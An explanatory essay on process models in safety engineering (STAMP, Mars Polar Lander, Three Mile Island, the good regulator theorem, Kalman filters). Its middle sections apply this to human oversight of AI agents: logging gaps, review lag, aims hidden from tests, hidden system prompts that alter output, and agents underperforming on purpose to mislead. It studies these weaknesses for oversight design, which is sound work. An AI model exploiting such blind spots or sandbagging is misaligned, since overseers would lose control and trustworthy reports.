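# Controller process models and how they fail

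## What a process model is and how a wrong one causes harm

A process model is the picture of a system that a controller uses to decide what to do. A controller is a person, computer program or organisation that chooses actions meant to keep the system within safe limits. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and industrial processes. Safety engineers adopted it because it explains accidents in which no part breaks and nobody is incompetent. In these accidents, the controller gives a command that would suit the situation in its model, but the actual situation is different.

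A household thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. The thermostat is the controller, and the room is the controlled process. The control action is switching the heating element on or off, and the feedback is the temperature reading from a sensor. The thermostat stores the latest reading and the temperature the householder wants, and these two numbers make up most of its process model. Its control algorithm turns the heating on when the reading is below the setting and off when the reading reaches it. Because the algorithm uses the stored reading rather than the room's actual temperature, a thermostat with an ice pack against its sensor will keep heating a room that is already too hot, even though none of its parts is faulty.

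Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made process models central to the study of accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes models that range from a simple one for a thermostat to one for air traffic control, which has a large number of variables. She argues that every process model must contain the same types of information: the required relationship among the system's variables (the control laws), their current values, and the ways the process can change from one state to another. In a program, this information is in the code and its stored values, and the program "believes" something only in that sense. A person's process model is called a mental model.

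A controller can be wrong about any of the three. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. Leveson re-examines the accident in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). The operators were wrong about the present state because the reactor had too few temperature sensors to show the hotspots forming inside it. They were wrong about how the variables related because they and the designers thought the nitrogen flow was not critical, and the work instructions left it out. They were also wrong about how the process could change. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, would not react with the catalyst and that a runaway reaction was therefore impossible. The operators thought the startup was too slow, so they added heat. More sensors would have corrected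 the first error but might not have prevented the explosion, because operators who were sure a runaway was impossible could still have misinterpreted a rising temperature.

Leveson adopts four conditions for control from earlier work. The controller must have a goal, such as holding the set temperature. It must be able to affect the system (the action condition) and to find out what state the system is in (the observability condition). It must also be or contain a model of the system, a requirement that control theorists have tried to prove. One condition can fail while the others hold. For example, if the wire to the heater is cut, the thermostat's model stays accurate, but the thermostat can no longer control the temperature.

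### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson's account of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next, and try to prevent it with stronger parts, spare parts and barriers between failures. In STAMP, a system has safety constraints, such as that a ferry must close its doors before it leaves port, or that a lander's engines must run until it reaches the ground. Controllers at several levels, from the software on a valve up to company managers and regulators, have to enforce those constraints on the level below. When they do not, the system enters a hazard, a state that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A broken part can cause this, but it can also happen when every part works.

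Leveson and Thomas (2018) collect cases of the second sort in a handbook for engineers. In one, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the weapons software to substitute another missile whenever the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody involved knew about that feature. The pilot followed his instructions, and the software did what its designers intended. The pilot's model lacked one transition, from "dummy selected" to "live missile away".

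The term "wrong process model" helps explain an accident once the investigator can say which belief was false, how it came to be false and what command followed from it. Without those details, it may be little more than a new name for "mistake", because after almost any disaster an investigator can find somebody who believed something false. Leveson says that accidents, particularly those from interactions between working parts, most often result from a mismatch between model and process, but she supports this with striking cases and doesn't count how often it happens.

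### A wrong model or a wrong rule

A controller can also have the facts right and still do the wrong thing. A thermostat set to 20 degrees that correctly reads 25 and switches on the heating has a bad control algorithm. If an action would have been right had the controller's belief been true, the model was at fault. The two faults need different repairs, because better sensors will not fix a bad rule, and training people in a good rule will not help if they are wrong about the situation they are in.

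Mars Polar Lander is the standard example with an automated controller. The spacecraft arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth as planned, and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the board's reconstruction of the loss.

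Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. Deployment tests showed that these sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the craft was still hanging from its parachute. The software accepted a touchdown signal as genuine if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and most of the false signals lasted that long. The designers had intended the software to ignore any signal received before it started checking for touchdown at an altitude of 40 metres, but it kept the early signal in memory. When the checks started, the stored value already indicated a landing, so the software shut down the engines. The craft was then descending at about 13 metres per second. It would have hit the surface two or three seconds later at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

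Mars Polar Lander's rule to cut the engines on contact was correct. Leveson and Thomas explain that the engines had to stop immediately after landing or they would damage the craft. But a programming fault made the software's process model wrongly show that the craft had landed. A controller uses one rule to update its model from feedback and another to choose an action from the model, and the fault on Mars Polar Lander was in the updating rule.

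How the fault got into the code is a little less clear. Leveson and Thomas write that the software requirements did not mention the false signals. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, the requirements included an instruction to ignore such events but never described them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) records that engineers knew about the signals, and that neither the requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software was immune to them. These accounts are roughly consistent, since a programmer can be instructed to ignore early signals without learning that they are sure to come.

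The shutdown is also less certain than most retellings suggest, including Leveson and Thomas's, which presents it as fact. The board called it the probable cause and found the evidence compelling, but the lander sent no data during its descent, so the explanation can't be confirmed. JPL lists six other failure modes as plausible, including a landing site that the craft could not have survived.

The board's report describes a second wrong model, held by human reviewers. After losing a sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL set up a team of more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that might destroy the lander. Before the landing, the team identified a premature touchdown signal as a danger, but it had no concerns after Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the contractor, described the software's design and testing. The reviewers formed a false belief about the software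 because they accepted that description, but the testing had never shown what the software would do with a false signal at leg deployment.

Leveson's example of a human controller is the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He left the mooring believing that the doors to the car deck were shut, but they were open. Leaving would have been routine if the doors had been shut, so by the test above the fault was in his model rather than his rule, and better seamanship would not have helped. The remedy depends on where the belief came from. A captain who believes the doors are shut because of a false report needs accurate reports, while one who assumes it because he has heard nothing needs to be told whether they are shut.

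### How an action becomes unsafe, and how a model goes wrong

Leveson sorts the commands that follow from a wrong model into four kinds, which also serve as search terms in STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP:

1. The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the actual situation. The captain's departure is one.
2. The controller withholds a command that safety requires. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner that landed on a very wet runway, where its wheels slid over the water and did not spin as they should. The software therefore did not register a landing and blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft down, and it ran off the end of the runway.
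3. The controller gives a suitable command too early or too late.
4. The controller stops an action too soon or keeps it up too long. At Moerdijk the operators went on heating.

The kinds overlap. The lander's engine shutdown at 40 metres counts as an unsafe command, a correct command given too early, and braking thrust that stopped too soon. This overlap would make the list a poor basis for statistics, but it does no harm when the list is used to find dangers, since an analyst who misses one under the first heading may catch it under the third.

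Sometimes a controller's process model is wrong from the start. Nobody had given the Navy pilot a correct model of his weapons software, for example. Such an error usually comes from a human controller's training or a program's design.

Otherwise, the feedback is missing or false. Before an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, the crew were searching for a waypoint, a set of coordinates used in navigation, that they had already passed. The cockpit displays left out waypoints behind the aircraft, so they did not show where this one was. On the wet runway, the feedback was misleading because the wheels gave the readings of an aircraft in flight.

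A controller can also receive feedback and misread it. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the inertial reference system, which measures orientation, sent out an error message. The attitude control software processed the message as flight data, and the onboard computer sent the engine nozzles an unsafe command. People also misread feedback, as the Moerdijk operators did when they mistook their alarms for the normal noise of a startup. The Mars Polar Lander failure required two of these causes together, a false signal from the legs and software that failed to discard it.

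Delays can also make a process model wrong. A heater may take a moment to respond to its switch, the room takes longer to warm, and the sensor may report only at intervals. A controller that ignores these lags will have an out-of-date model. It detects no effect from its last command, repeats it, and gets both effects at once. Leveson adds that controllers often cannot observe a delay directly and have to infer it. This makes the fault easy to miss, because the readings are accurate but old.

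### The control loop of AI oversight

In her 2026 paper, Leveson observes that operators now spend less time running physical processes and more time supervising the automation that runs them. As a result, they now make errors because they are confused about the current state of the system. She predicts, in a single sentence, that introducing AI into process control will make this worse. Though she says little about AI, the control loop applies to AI systems with little change.

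When a company uses an AI agent to write and run code over many steps with little human help, the agent is the controlled process. It is also a controller, because it acts on the company's software and needs a model of that software to do so. The agent has several levels of overseers. An engineer approves individual actions, and a monitoring program blocks some of them automatically. A security team decides what the agent may reach. Managers decide which version of the AI model to use, and a regulator may oversee the managers. These overseers need different models. Leveson makes this point about oil companies, where a refinery manager has to know the state of the safety equipment and the chief executive needs a less detailed picture of far more sites. Similarly, the engineer has to know which files the agent is about to change, and the managers have to know whether engineers read what they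 approve.

The overseers' four main actions are to approve a step, restrict what the agent may do or reach, roll back its changes or the model version itself, and stop the agent. The overseer's process model should include the limits of rolling back, which can restore a file but can't recall an email.

Their feedback consists of logs of what the agent did, scores on tests, reports from users and staff, and reasoning traces, the text that an AI model writes while working towards an answer. From these they have to build a model with at least four things in it:

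- **Current activity**: what the agent is doing now, and on which systems.
- **Access**: which files, accounts, networks and tools it can reach.
- **Abilities**: what it could do with that access if it tried.
- **Aims**: which outcomes its behaviour tends towards, including in situations that nobody has tested.

Activity and access are part of the present state, while abilities and aims affect how that state can change. Abilities determine what could happen next, and aims make some of those possibilities more likely. Some of these are easier to know than others. A security team can read most of an agent's access off a list of permissions, if the list is complete. Logs show only the activity they record. A test score shows what the agent did under test conditions, but a low score leaves open whether it could have done better. No instrument measures aims directly, so overseers infer them from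 behaviour and reasoning traces. Unlike a thermometer reading, a reasoning trace is written by the system it is used to assess.

Each of the four kinds of unsafe control action has a counterpart here. The cases below are invented, and in each one the overseer's action would have been reasonable if the overseer's belief had been true.

| Unsafe control action | What the overseer believes | What is the case | What follows |
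|---|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | The agent is working on a test copy of a database | It is connected to the live one | The engineer approves a deletion |
| Withheld when needed | Quiet logs mean an idle agent | The agent is using a tool that the logs do not cover | Nobody stops it |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent has finished its task | It is halfway through moving data | The engineer revokes its access and leaves the data split between two systems |
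| Held for the wrong duration | A good test score means that the new version is safe without restrictions | The test did not cover the agent's new tools | The team lifts the restrictions too soon |

Some failures of oversight fall outside the table because they occur even when the process model is accurate. A company may know that its agent can reach the live database and approve the work anyway because a deadline is close. The problem is the company's decision rule, so more logging would only give it more detail about a risk it has already accepted. Or an engineer may see what is going wrong but have no permission to stop the agent. The engineer then lacks the action condition, which a better process model can't provide.

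## Why a controller needs a model, and how feedback keeps it accurate

The requirement that a controller be or contain a model of its system goes back to a 1970 proof by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Designers at the time regarded using a model as just one of several ways to build a controller. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a model was necessary. They wrote that, given such a proof, an engineer planning traffic control for an airport could begin with a model without worrying that the work might turn out to be useless.

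The paper proves a much weaker claim than its title states. Later researchers have added conditions under which something like the title's claim does follow. These conditions matter in practice because they separate controllers that need a detailed model from those that can work with almost none.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby call a controller a regulator. Something happens in the system, such as an aircraft arriving short of fuel, and the regulator responds. The event and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, a number for how much they vary. If each outcome z has probability p(z), the entropy is

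H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely outcomes and zero when the outcome is always the same. The best regulator is the one that gives the outcomes the lowest entropy.

The proof starts from the assumption that a best regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then shift a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. That would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy. Going from 50–50 to 60–40, for example, lowers it from 1 bit to 0.97. The original regulator therefore wasn't the best, so a best regulator must produce a single outcome for each event.

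The regulator may still pick at random among several responses that all lead to that outcome. Keeping only one of them doesn't change the entropy, and it leaves a simpler regulator with one fixed response to each event. The response is then a function of the event, and Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulator a model of the system.

A regulator that responds to everything in the same way counts as a model under Conant and Ashby's definition, because its response to each event is fixed, though few people would call it one. Their measure of success is also odd, since a heating system that holds a room at 50 degrees forever has an entropy of zero, which is a perfect score. They acknowledge that regulators that aren't models can do equally well, though these are unnecessarily complicated. They also note that their proof assumes the system's events keep the same frequencies, so if the frequencies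 slowly change, the model has to change too.

The most damaging criticism of the theorem is that its proof assumes the regulator knows the exact state of the system. John Wentworth makes this point in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and suggests that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The hard part of most real control is working out the state from incomplete feedback, as the Moerdijk operators had to do with sensors missing.

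### When a controller has to keep a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator only some data about the system and judges it by how good its outcomes are on average. If two sets of data support the same probabilities for the system's state, the same decision is best for both. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it calculated those probabilities and then discarded the data, though its internal workings could be different.

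To show that a regulator must hold a model, Wentworth splits the information it receives into two rounds. The regulator first receives some data and stores a summary of it, and only later learns which decision it has to make. Wentworth assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, stores no more than it needs to make them, and could face many different problems in the second round. He proves that, under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to a list of the system's possible states with the probability of each.

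Suppose an engineer watches a plant overnight and leaves a note for the day shift. If the day shift only has to decide whether to shut the plant down, a one-word note is enough. If it may have to decide anything from ordering a part to evacuating the site, the note has to give the probability of each fault. A 60 percent chance of a leak might justify a shutdown but not an evacuation, while a 90 percent chance might justify both.

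A summary that leaves out too much has a cost, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calculates it. His proof concerns an agent that bets on what it will observe next. Suppose that an event has a 90 percent chance after one history and a 10 percent chance after another, but both histories leave the agent's memory in the same state. An agent that could tell them apart would win 90 percent of its bets. This one wins half of them on average, however it bets, which is 44 percent short of the best possible result. In general the shortfall is at least

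q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

where γ is how far the chances lie from even (0.4 here) and q is how often such a confusion comes up.

If q is zero, the guaranteed loss is also zero. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test. Operators can therefore run a plant well for years while being wrong about whether a liquid reacts with a catalyst, as long as nothing in those years depends on it.

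A group at Google DeepMind has tied world models to what an agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned how its environment changes. They extract this knowledge by making the agent choose between incompatible goals. One goal might be that an action has a certain effect at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other that it has the effect more often than that. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of k at which it switches gives away the probability of the effect. For an effect with true probability P, the estimate is wrong by at most

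√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can complete in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption behind the bound. The recovered model's average error still fell as the agents learned to manage longer goals.

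The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If P is 0.001, an agent with goals of 101 steps and the same δ can be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. It could treat the event as impossible and still count as highly competent. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions. This is a serious gap for safety, because the transition that destroys a plant may be one that nobody there has seen.

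Their proof assumes that the environment's rules never change and that the agent observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the second assumption and allows agents that act partly at random. However, the goals in this extension refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that can observe nothing useful needs no model.

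### Controllers that seem to have no model

Any claim that every controller needs a detailed internal model faces fair objections. A thermostat works well without anything most people would call a picture of the house. Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems, have produced many agents that do their job with no apparent model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can simply keep sensing and reacting.

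Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, answer them by changing what counts as having a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensors. The observer starts with a list of pairs, each containing a controller state and an environment state. Every pair must be acceptable and must lead to another pair on the list. When the controller is in a given state, its belief is the set of environment states paired with that state on the list.

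Suppose that a thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls to 20 degrees and off when it reaches 23, and that the temperature changes by 1 degree a minute. The temperature keeps cycling between those limits. It is 20, 21 or 22 while the heating is on, and 23, 22 or 21 while it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as an estimate that the room is between 20 and 22 degrees, and "off" as an estimate that it is between 21 and 23. The switch is the thermostat's only memory. An ice pack on the sensor would keep the switch on even after the room passed 22 degrees, and the estimate would then be wrong.

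Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state and so has a single belief that never changes. Their example of the opposite extreme is a detective, whose picture of the case changes with every clue. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues has a matching exception. They prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not know the environment's transition probabilities. A thermostat comes close to this case because its designer knew that a heater warms a room and wired that knowledge in. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a thermostat works only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. If an electrician connected one to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room. To keep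 working after such changes, a controller would need a model of what each mechanism does.

A controller that reacts to errors must also let them happen first. In Conant and Ashby's example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools, but the cow seldom relies on it because its nervous system responds to cold air on the skin before the blood cools. A controller that acts on causes in this way can in principle remove all variation, which one that acts only on errors can never do. Acting on causes is worthwhile wherever the first error could be an explosion, but it requires a connection, built in or learned, between a cause such as cold air and its later effect.

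By Leveson's standard, a controller's model must be complete enough that the controller does not violate a safety constraint. A model with only a switch and two temperatures may meet this standard in a living room, but it would not in a reactor that can overheat beyond recovery.

### Prediction and correction

A controller with a good model still has to keep it up to date. It does this by repeating two steps. First it predicts the present state from its last estimate, and then it corrects the prediction when a reading arrives. If the model expects no change, the prediction is just the old estimate, and the rule is

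new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the controller gives to the reading. If the controller's model predicts that the water in a tank is 50 cm deep and a gauge shows 54 cm, the difference of 4 cm is the residual. With K at 0.5, the controller adds half the residual to its prediction, so the new estimate is 52 cm.

With K at 1, the controller would replace its estimate with each new reading, so a noisy gauge would make the estimate jump about. A small K averages out the noise over many readings, but it also makes the estimate slow to follow real changes.

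Suppose now that a valve is leaking into the tank, so that the level rises by 1 cm a minute. The controller believes that the valve is shut and expects no change. Its gauge is perfectly accurate and gives one reading a minute. Call the error after one correction e. By the next reading the level has risen by another centimetre, so the error is e + 1. The correction removes a fraction K of this and leaves (1 − K)(e + 1). The error stops growing once this equals the e that it started from:

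e = (1 − K)(e + 1), which gives e = (1 − K) / K

The lasting error is 9 cm at K = 0.1 and 1 cm at K = 0.5. At K = 0.1, the controller stays 9 cm wrong for as long as the leak continues, even though it receives a perfect reading every minute.

The table compares this lag with the benefit of a small K. The last column applies when the level is steady and the gauge is noisy. The typical error of the estimate is then √(K / (2 − K)) times that of a single reading.

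| K | Lasting error if the level rises 1 cm a minute | Random error, compared with a single reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 cm | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 cm | 58% |
| 1 | none | 100% |

A better model avoids this trade-off. If the model accounts for the leak by adding 1 cm to each prediction, the controller's error shrinks towards zero at any K above zero. The residuals can also reveal that something is wrong before anyone finds the leak. At K = 0.1, the residual settles at 10 cm and always has the same sign, whereas under a correct model the residuals would average zero. Engineers can test residuals for such patterns.

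A controller whose model assumes the level never changes does worse still. If the level were constant, the sensible estimate would be the average of all the readings, because each new one helps to cancel the noise. Taking this average is the same as setting K to 1/t at the t-th reading, so each reading moves the estimate by a smaller share of the gap than the one before. Suppose the readings in the leaking tank are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to t cm. Their average is (t + 1)/2 while the true level is t, so the error is (t − 1)/2. The error is 5 cm after 11 readings and 50 cm after 101, and it keeps growing.

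This is a simple case of a well-known fault in the Kalman filter, a standard method for choosing K in navigation and many other kinds of control. The filter sets K by comparing the uncertainty of its estimate with the noise of the sensor. If its designers specify that the state never changes, and it starts with no information, it arrives at K = 1/t. Engineers say the filter diverges when its estimate drifts away from the truth while its calculated uncertainty stays small. In the basic version of the filter, this uncertainty depends on the designers' assumptions and the number of readings, but not on their values. In the tank, the calculated uncertainty therefore shrinks at every step while the error grows.

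The usual remedy is to include some random change at each step in the filter's model, which stops K from falling to zero. For K to settle at 0.1, the variance of this change must be about 1 percent of the sensor noise's variance, and for K to settle at 0.5, it must be 50 percent. New readings then continue to correct the filter's estimate, but during a steady leak the estimate still lags by the amount shown in the table.

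An overseer can get into a similar position, even though people don't compute averages this way. If an overseer has read 200 harmless logs from an AI agent and gives each equal weight, the next log will move their estimate of the agent's behavior only about half a percent of the way toward what that log shows. If the agent received new tools last week, most of those 200 logs describe how it behaved without them.

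Some researchers want to automate this sort of estimate for AI systems. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a monitoring program that treats the AI system as a black box. The program keeps an estimate of a hidden state and uses it to predict the next observable interaction. The hidden state changes with the observed behaviour and with the monitor's interventions, which influence the system's next action but do not fully determine it. This design can estimate only the parts of the hidden state that affect behaviour.

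### What readings can and cannot reveal

Control theorists call a system observable if someone who knows how it works can determine its internal state from its outputs. Some systems are not observable even with perfect sensors and unlimited time.

If the tank's level and the acidity of its water are both unknown, and the only instrument is the level gauge, no number of readings will reveal the acidity. Acidity has no effect on the level, so a tank of acid and a tank of pure water, both 50 cm deep, will always give the same readings.

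Now let the unknowns be the level and a constant inflow, which adds to the level at every step. If the gauge shows 50 cm and then 53, the inflow is 3 cm per step. Two readings are enough, although nobody has installed a flow meter. The general test for systems of this simple, linear kind is to write each reading in terms of the unknowns:

| Reading | Level and acidity | Level and inflow |
|---|---|---|
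| First | 1 × level + 0 × acidity | 1 × level + 0 × inflow |
| Second | 1 × level + 0 × acidity | 1 × level + 1 × inflow |

A linear system is observable when its readings supply as many independent equations as it has unknowns. In the inflow example, the readings supply two independent equations for two unknowns, but in the acidity example they only repeat the same equation.

The leak in the earlier example was an inflow that the controller's model did not include. If the model had included an unknown inflow, the controller could have calculated it from two accurate readings, though a noisy gauge would have required more. This calculation also relies on the rest of the model being right. A faulty gauge whose zero point drifts up by 3 cm a minute gives the same readings as an accurate gauge in a tank filling at that rate. If both explanations are possible, the controller can't tell which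 is correct from the level gauge alone.

Some hidden facts affect the readings only under certain conditions. A crack high in the wall of the tank makes no difference until the water reaches it, so a controller can't detect it from a year of readings taken below that height. An AI agent's aims could be hidden in the same way if they affect its behaviour only in situations that have not yet come up. An overseer can try to create such a situation in a test, as an engineer might fill the tank to the brim, but this helps only if the test reproduces the condition that matters.

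In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) prove that language models are observable, using a narrow definition of "state". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text in the model's context window, the stretch of text that it can take into account. The paper defines this window as the state. The state is then nearly the same thing as the output, so the proof is short. Every token the model writes goes into the window, so a reader who has seen t tokens of output knows the last t entries. Once the output has filled the window, the reader knows all of it.

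The result fails when the window contains text the user cannot see, such as the system prompts that providers often place there. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different one-token prompts on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, both now very old models, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of prompts that produced identical text made up 35 percent of the total for GPT-2 and 20 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. A well-chosen question can help a user tell hidden prompts apart. In a further test on GPT-2, an optimised question reduced the largest group to about 1 percent, but it still did not distinguish all the prompts.

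They also built hidden prompts that left the output unchanged up to a chosen point and then altered it, for example by adding a link. Until that point, a user could not tell the altered system from a harmless one. Building these prompts took less than ten minutes on ordinary graphics cards.

Liu and colleagues also prove that some models that feed strings of numbers back to themselves instead of tokens are unobservable even without a hidden prompt, because the numbers can differ in ways that never show up in the words.

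What an overseer can observe therefore depends on their access. The provider can read the system prompt, but a customer or an outside auditor may not be able to. An overseer who sees an agent's final answers but not its reasoning trace also has only partial access, and whether the trace is trustworthy is a separate question. Even the full context window does not list the model's abilities and aims, which an overseer needs to know about. Someone with the whole window and the model's weights can recompute every number inside the model and still not know what those numbers mean.

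Nayebi's theorems address a different way of looking inside an agent, inferring its predictions from its choices. Bets at even odds reveal very little, because an agent that gives an event a 60 percent chance and one that gives it 90 percent will both bet on it. Offering the same bet at many odds reveals more, because the point at which the agent changes sides shows the probability it assigns to the event. This method applies to agents in general. Like the method of Richens and colleagues, it assumes that the agent chooses nearly as well as it can, so an agent that chose badly on purpose would give a false picture of what it knows.

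### How far behind a late reading is

When something changes at a steady rate, an old reading is wrong by the rate of change multiplied by the reading's age. If a tank fills by 1 cm a minute and the reading is 5 minutes old, the level is 5 cm higher than the reading. A controller that knows the rate and the age can correct the reading by adding the difference.

The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical AI agent that takes 20 actions a minute and whose overseer reads each log entry 30 minutes after the event. At any moment, the overseer has not seen the last 20 × 30 = 600 actions. Adding a correction does not help here, because the overseer knows how many actions are missing but not what they were. If one action in a hundred cannot be undone, the unseen actions include about six that are irreversible.

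Every delay gives the agent time to take more actions. If the overseer needs another 3 minutes to decide that something is wrong and cut off the agent's access, the agent takes 60 more actions. A faster agent can also cancel out an improvement in reporting. Cutting the reporting lag from 30 minutes to 5 brings the unseen actions down to 100, but an agent that works six times as fast brings them back up to 600.

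A lag of this size can build up even if the logs arrive instantly. Suppose the overseer can read only 10 actions a minute. After an hour, the agent has taken 1,200 actions and the overseer has read 600, the last of which happened half an hour earlier. After two hours, the overseer is an hour behind, with 1,200 actions unread. This gap has no upper limit, like the error of the controller that averages all its readings.

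The company could hire more readers, or have them check only a sample and never see the other actions. It could also pause the agent whenever 100 actions are waiting for review. This limits the backlog no matter how fast the agent is, but in the long run the agent can work no faster than its overseer reads. If the limit were zero, the overseer would in effect approve every action in advance.

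## How people who supervise automation come to hold a wrong picture

An overseer who reads every log entry on time can still be wrong about what the system is doing. People choose where to look, interpret what they see based on experience, and often stop looking once they have an explanation that fits, whereas a Kalman filter handles each reading by a fixed rule.

Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, uses the term situation awareness for a person's current understanding of a changing situation. Her theory has three levels: a person perceives a signal, comprehends what it means, and projects what will happen next. An engineer whose agent has connected to a live database instead of the test copy has to notice the log entry, realise that it names the live database, and foresee that the agent's next step will overwrite customers' records. A failure at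 any level leaves the engineer with no reason to step in, but the fix depends on the level, since a louder alert helps an engineer who missed the entry but not one who read it and thought it harmless.

Endsley says that attention and working memory (the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once) critically limit this process. Extra displays therefore have a drawback, because each one competes for both.

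### Beliefs about state, behaviour and environment

The three levels show where understanding failed, but not which belief was false. In *Engineering for Humans* (2017), Megan France and John Thomas, who worked on STPA at MIT, extended the method to help find that belief and explain why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person taking it. The analyst asks how the operator chose the action, what the operator believed about the system, and where those beliefs came from. The extension divides the beliefs into those about the system's present state, its behavior, and its environment, which includes the weather and what other controllers are likely to do.

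When a container terminal at a port in the Netherlands closes, the port's managers use road signs to divert trucks to a holding area, but many drivers ignore the signs. *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) uses France's questions to list possible reasons. A driver may think the terminal is about to reopen, which is a belief about its state. Or the driver may know it is closed but not believe that the holding area is the quickest way in, which is a belief about how the system behaves. A driver may also expect the terminal's managers to make an exception, which is a belief about other controllers. A sign reading "terminal closed" would correct only the first of these beliefs. These reasons are hypotheses, because the researchers had interviewed port managers but not yet drivers.

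Phillips and colleagues also criticise the method they used, arguing that people don't first build a picture and then act on it. A driver may go to the terminal to see whether it is open, and what drivers want affects which signs they notice. Answering any one of France's questions therefore tends to answer the others. France herself accepted that no internal algorithm can explain human decisions, which depend on fatigue and emotion as well as belief.

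The method's main use so far has been to help engineers think about people. France's 2017 thesis, *Engineering for humans*, compares four versions of an automated parking system that leave different amounts of work to the driver. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), Harrington still saw a risk that analysts without human factors expertise would miss unsafe interactions, and proposed a further procedure to help them.

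### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped at a nuclear plant on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant's reactor heated water under such high pressure that it could not boil. Without the pumps, this water grew hotter and its pressure rose. As designed, a relief valve opened to let some of it out and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open for more than two hours, and the water that cooled the reactor's core drained out through it.

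The control room had an indicator light for this valve. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then found a reassuring or mistaken explanation for each of several other readings.

| What the operators observed | What they concluded | What was happening | What they did |
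|---|---|---|---|
| The valve light showed the command to close | The valve was shut | The valve was stuck open | Left a backup valve open that could have stopped the leak |
| The water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure | The system had too much water | Water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam pushed the remaining water into the tank | Cut the emergency water supply and drained off more coolant |
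| The pipe below the relief valve was hot | The heat was left over from the valve's brief opening | Coolant was still escaping through the pipe | Dismissed the reading |
| The coolant pumps shook violently | The shaking might damage the pumps or pipes | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | Switched the pumps off |

The water level reading did more harm than the better-known valve light. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators responded to the reading by cutting the flow to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission found that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

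They cut the flow because their instructors had taught them never to let the system fill completely with water, which would have made its pressure hard to control. They judged how full it was by the level in the pressurizer. That works as long as the water in the reactor stays liquid, as it always does in normal operation. A superintendent who arrived before 5 a.m. later testified that he had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low. The training simulator could not reproduce this combination. Nothing in the operators' daily work had ever tested their false belief about how the level related to the amount of water.

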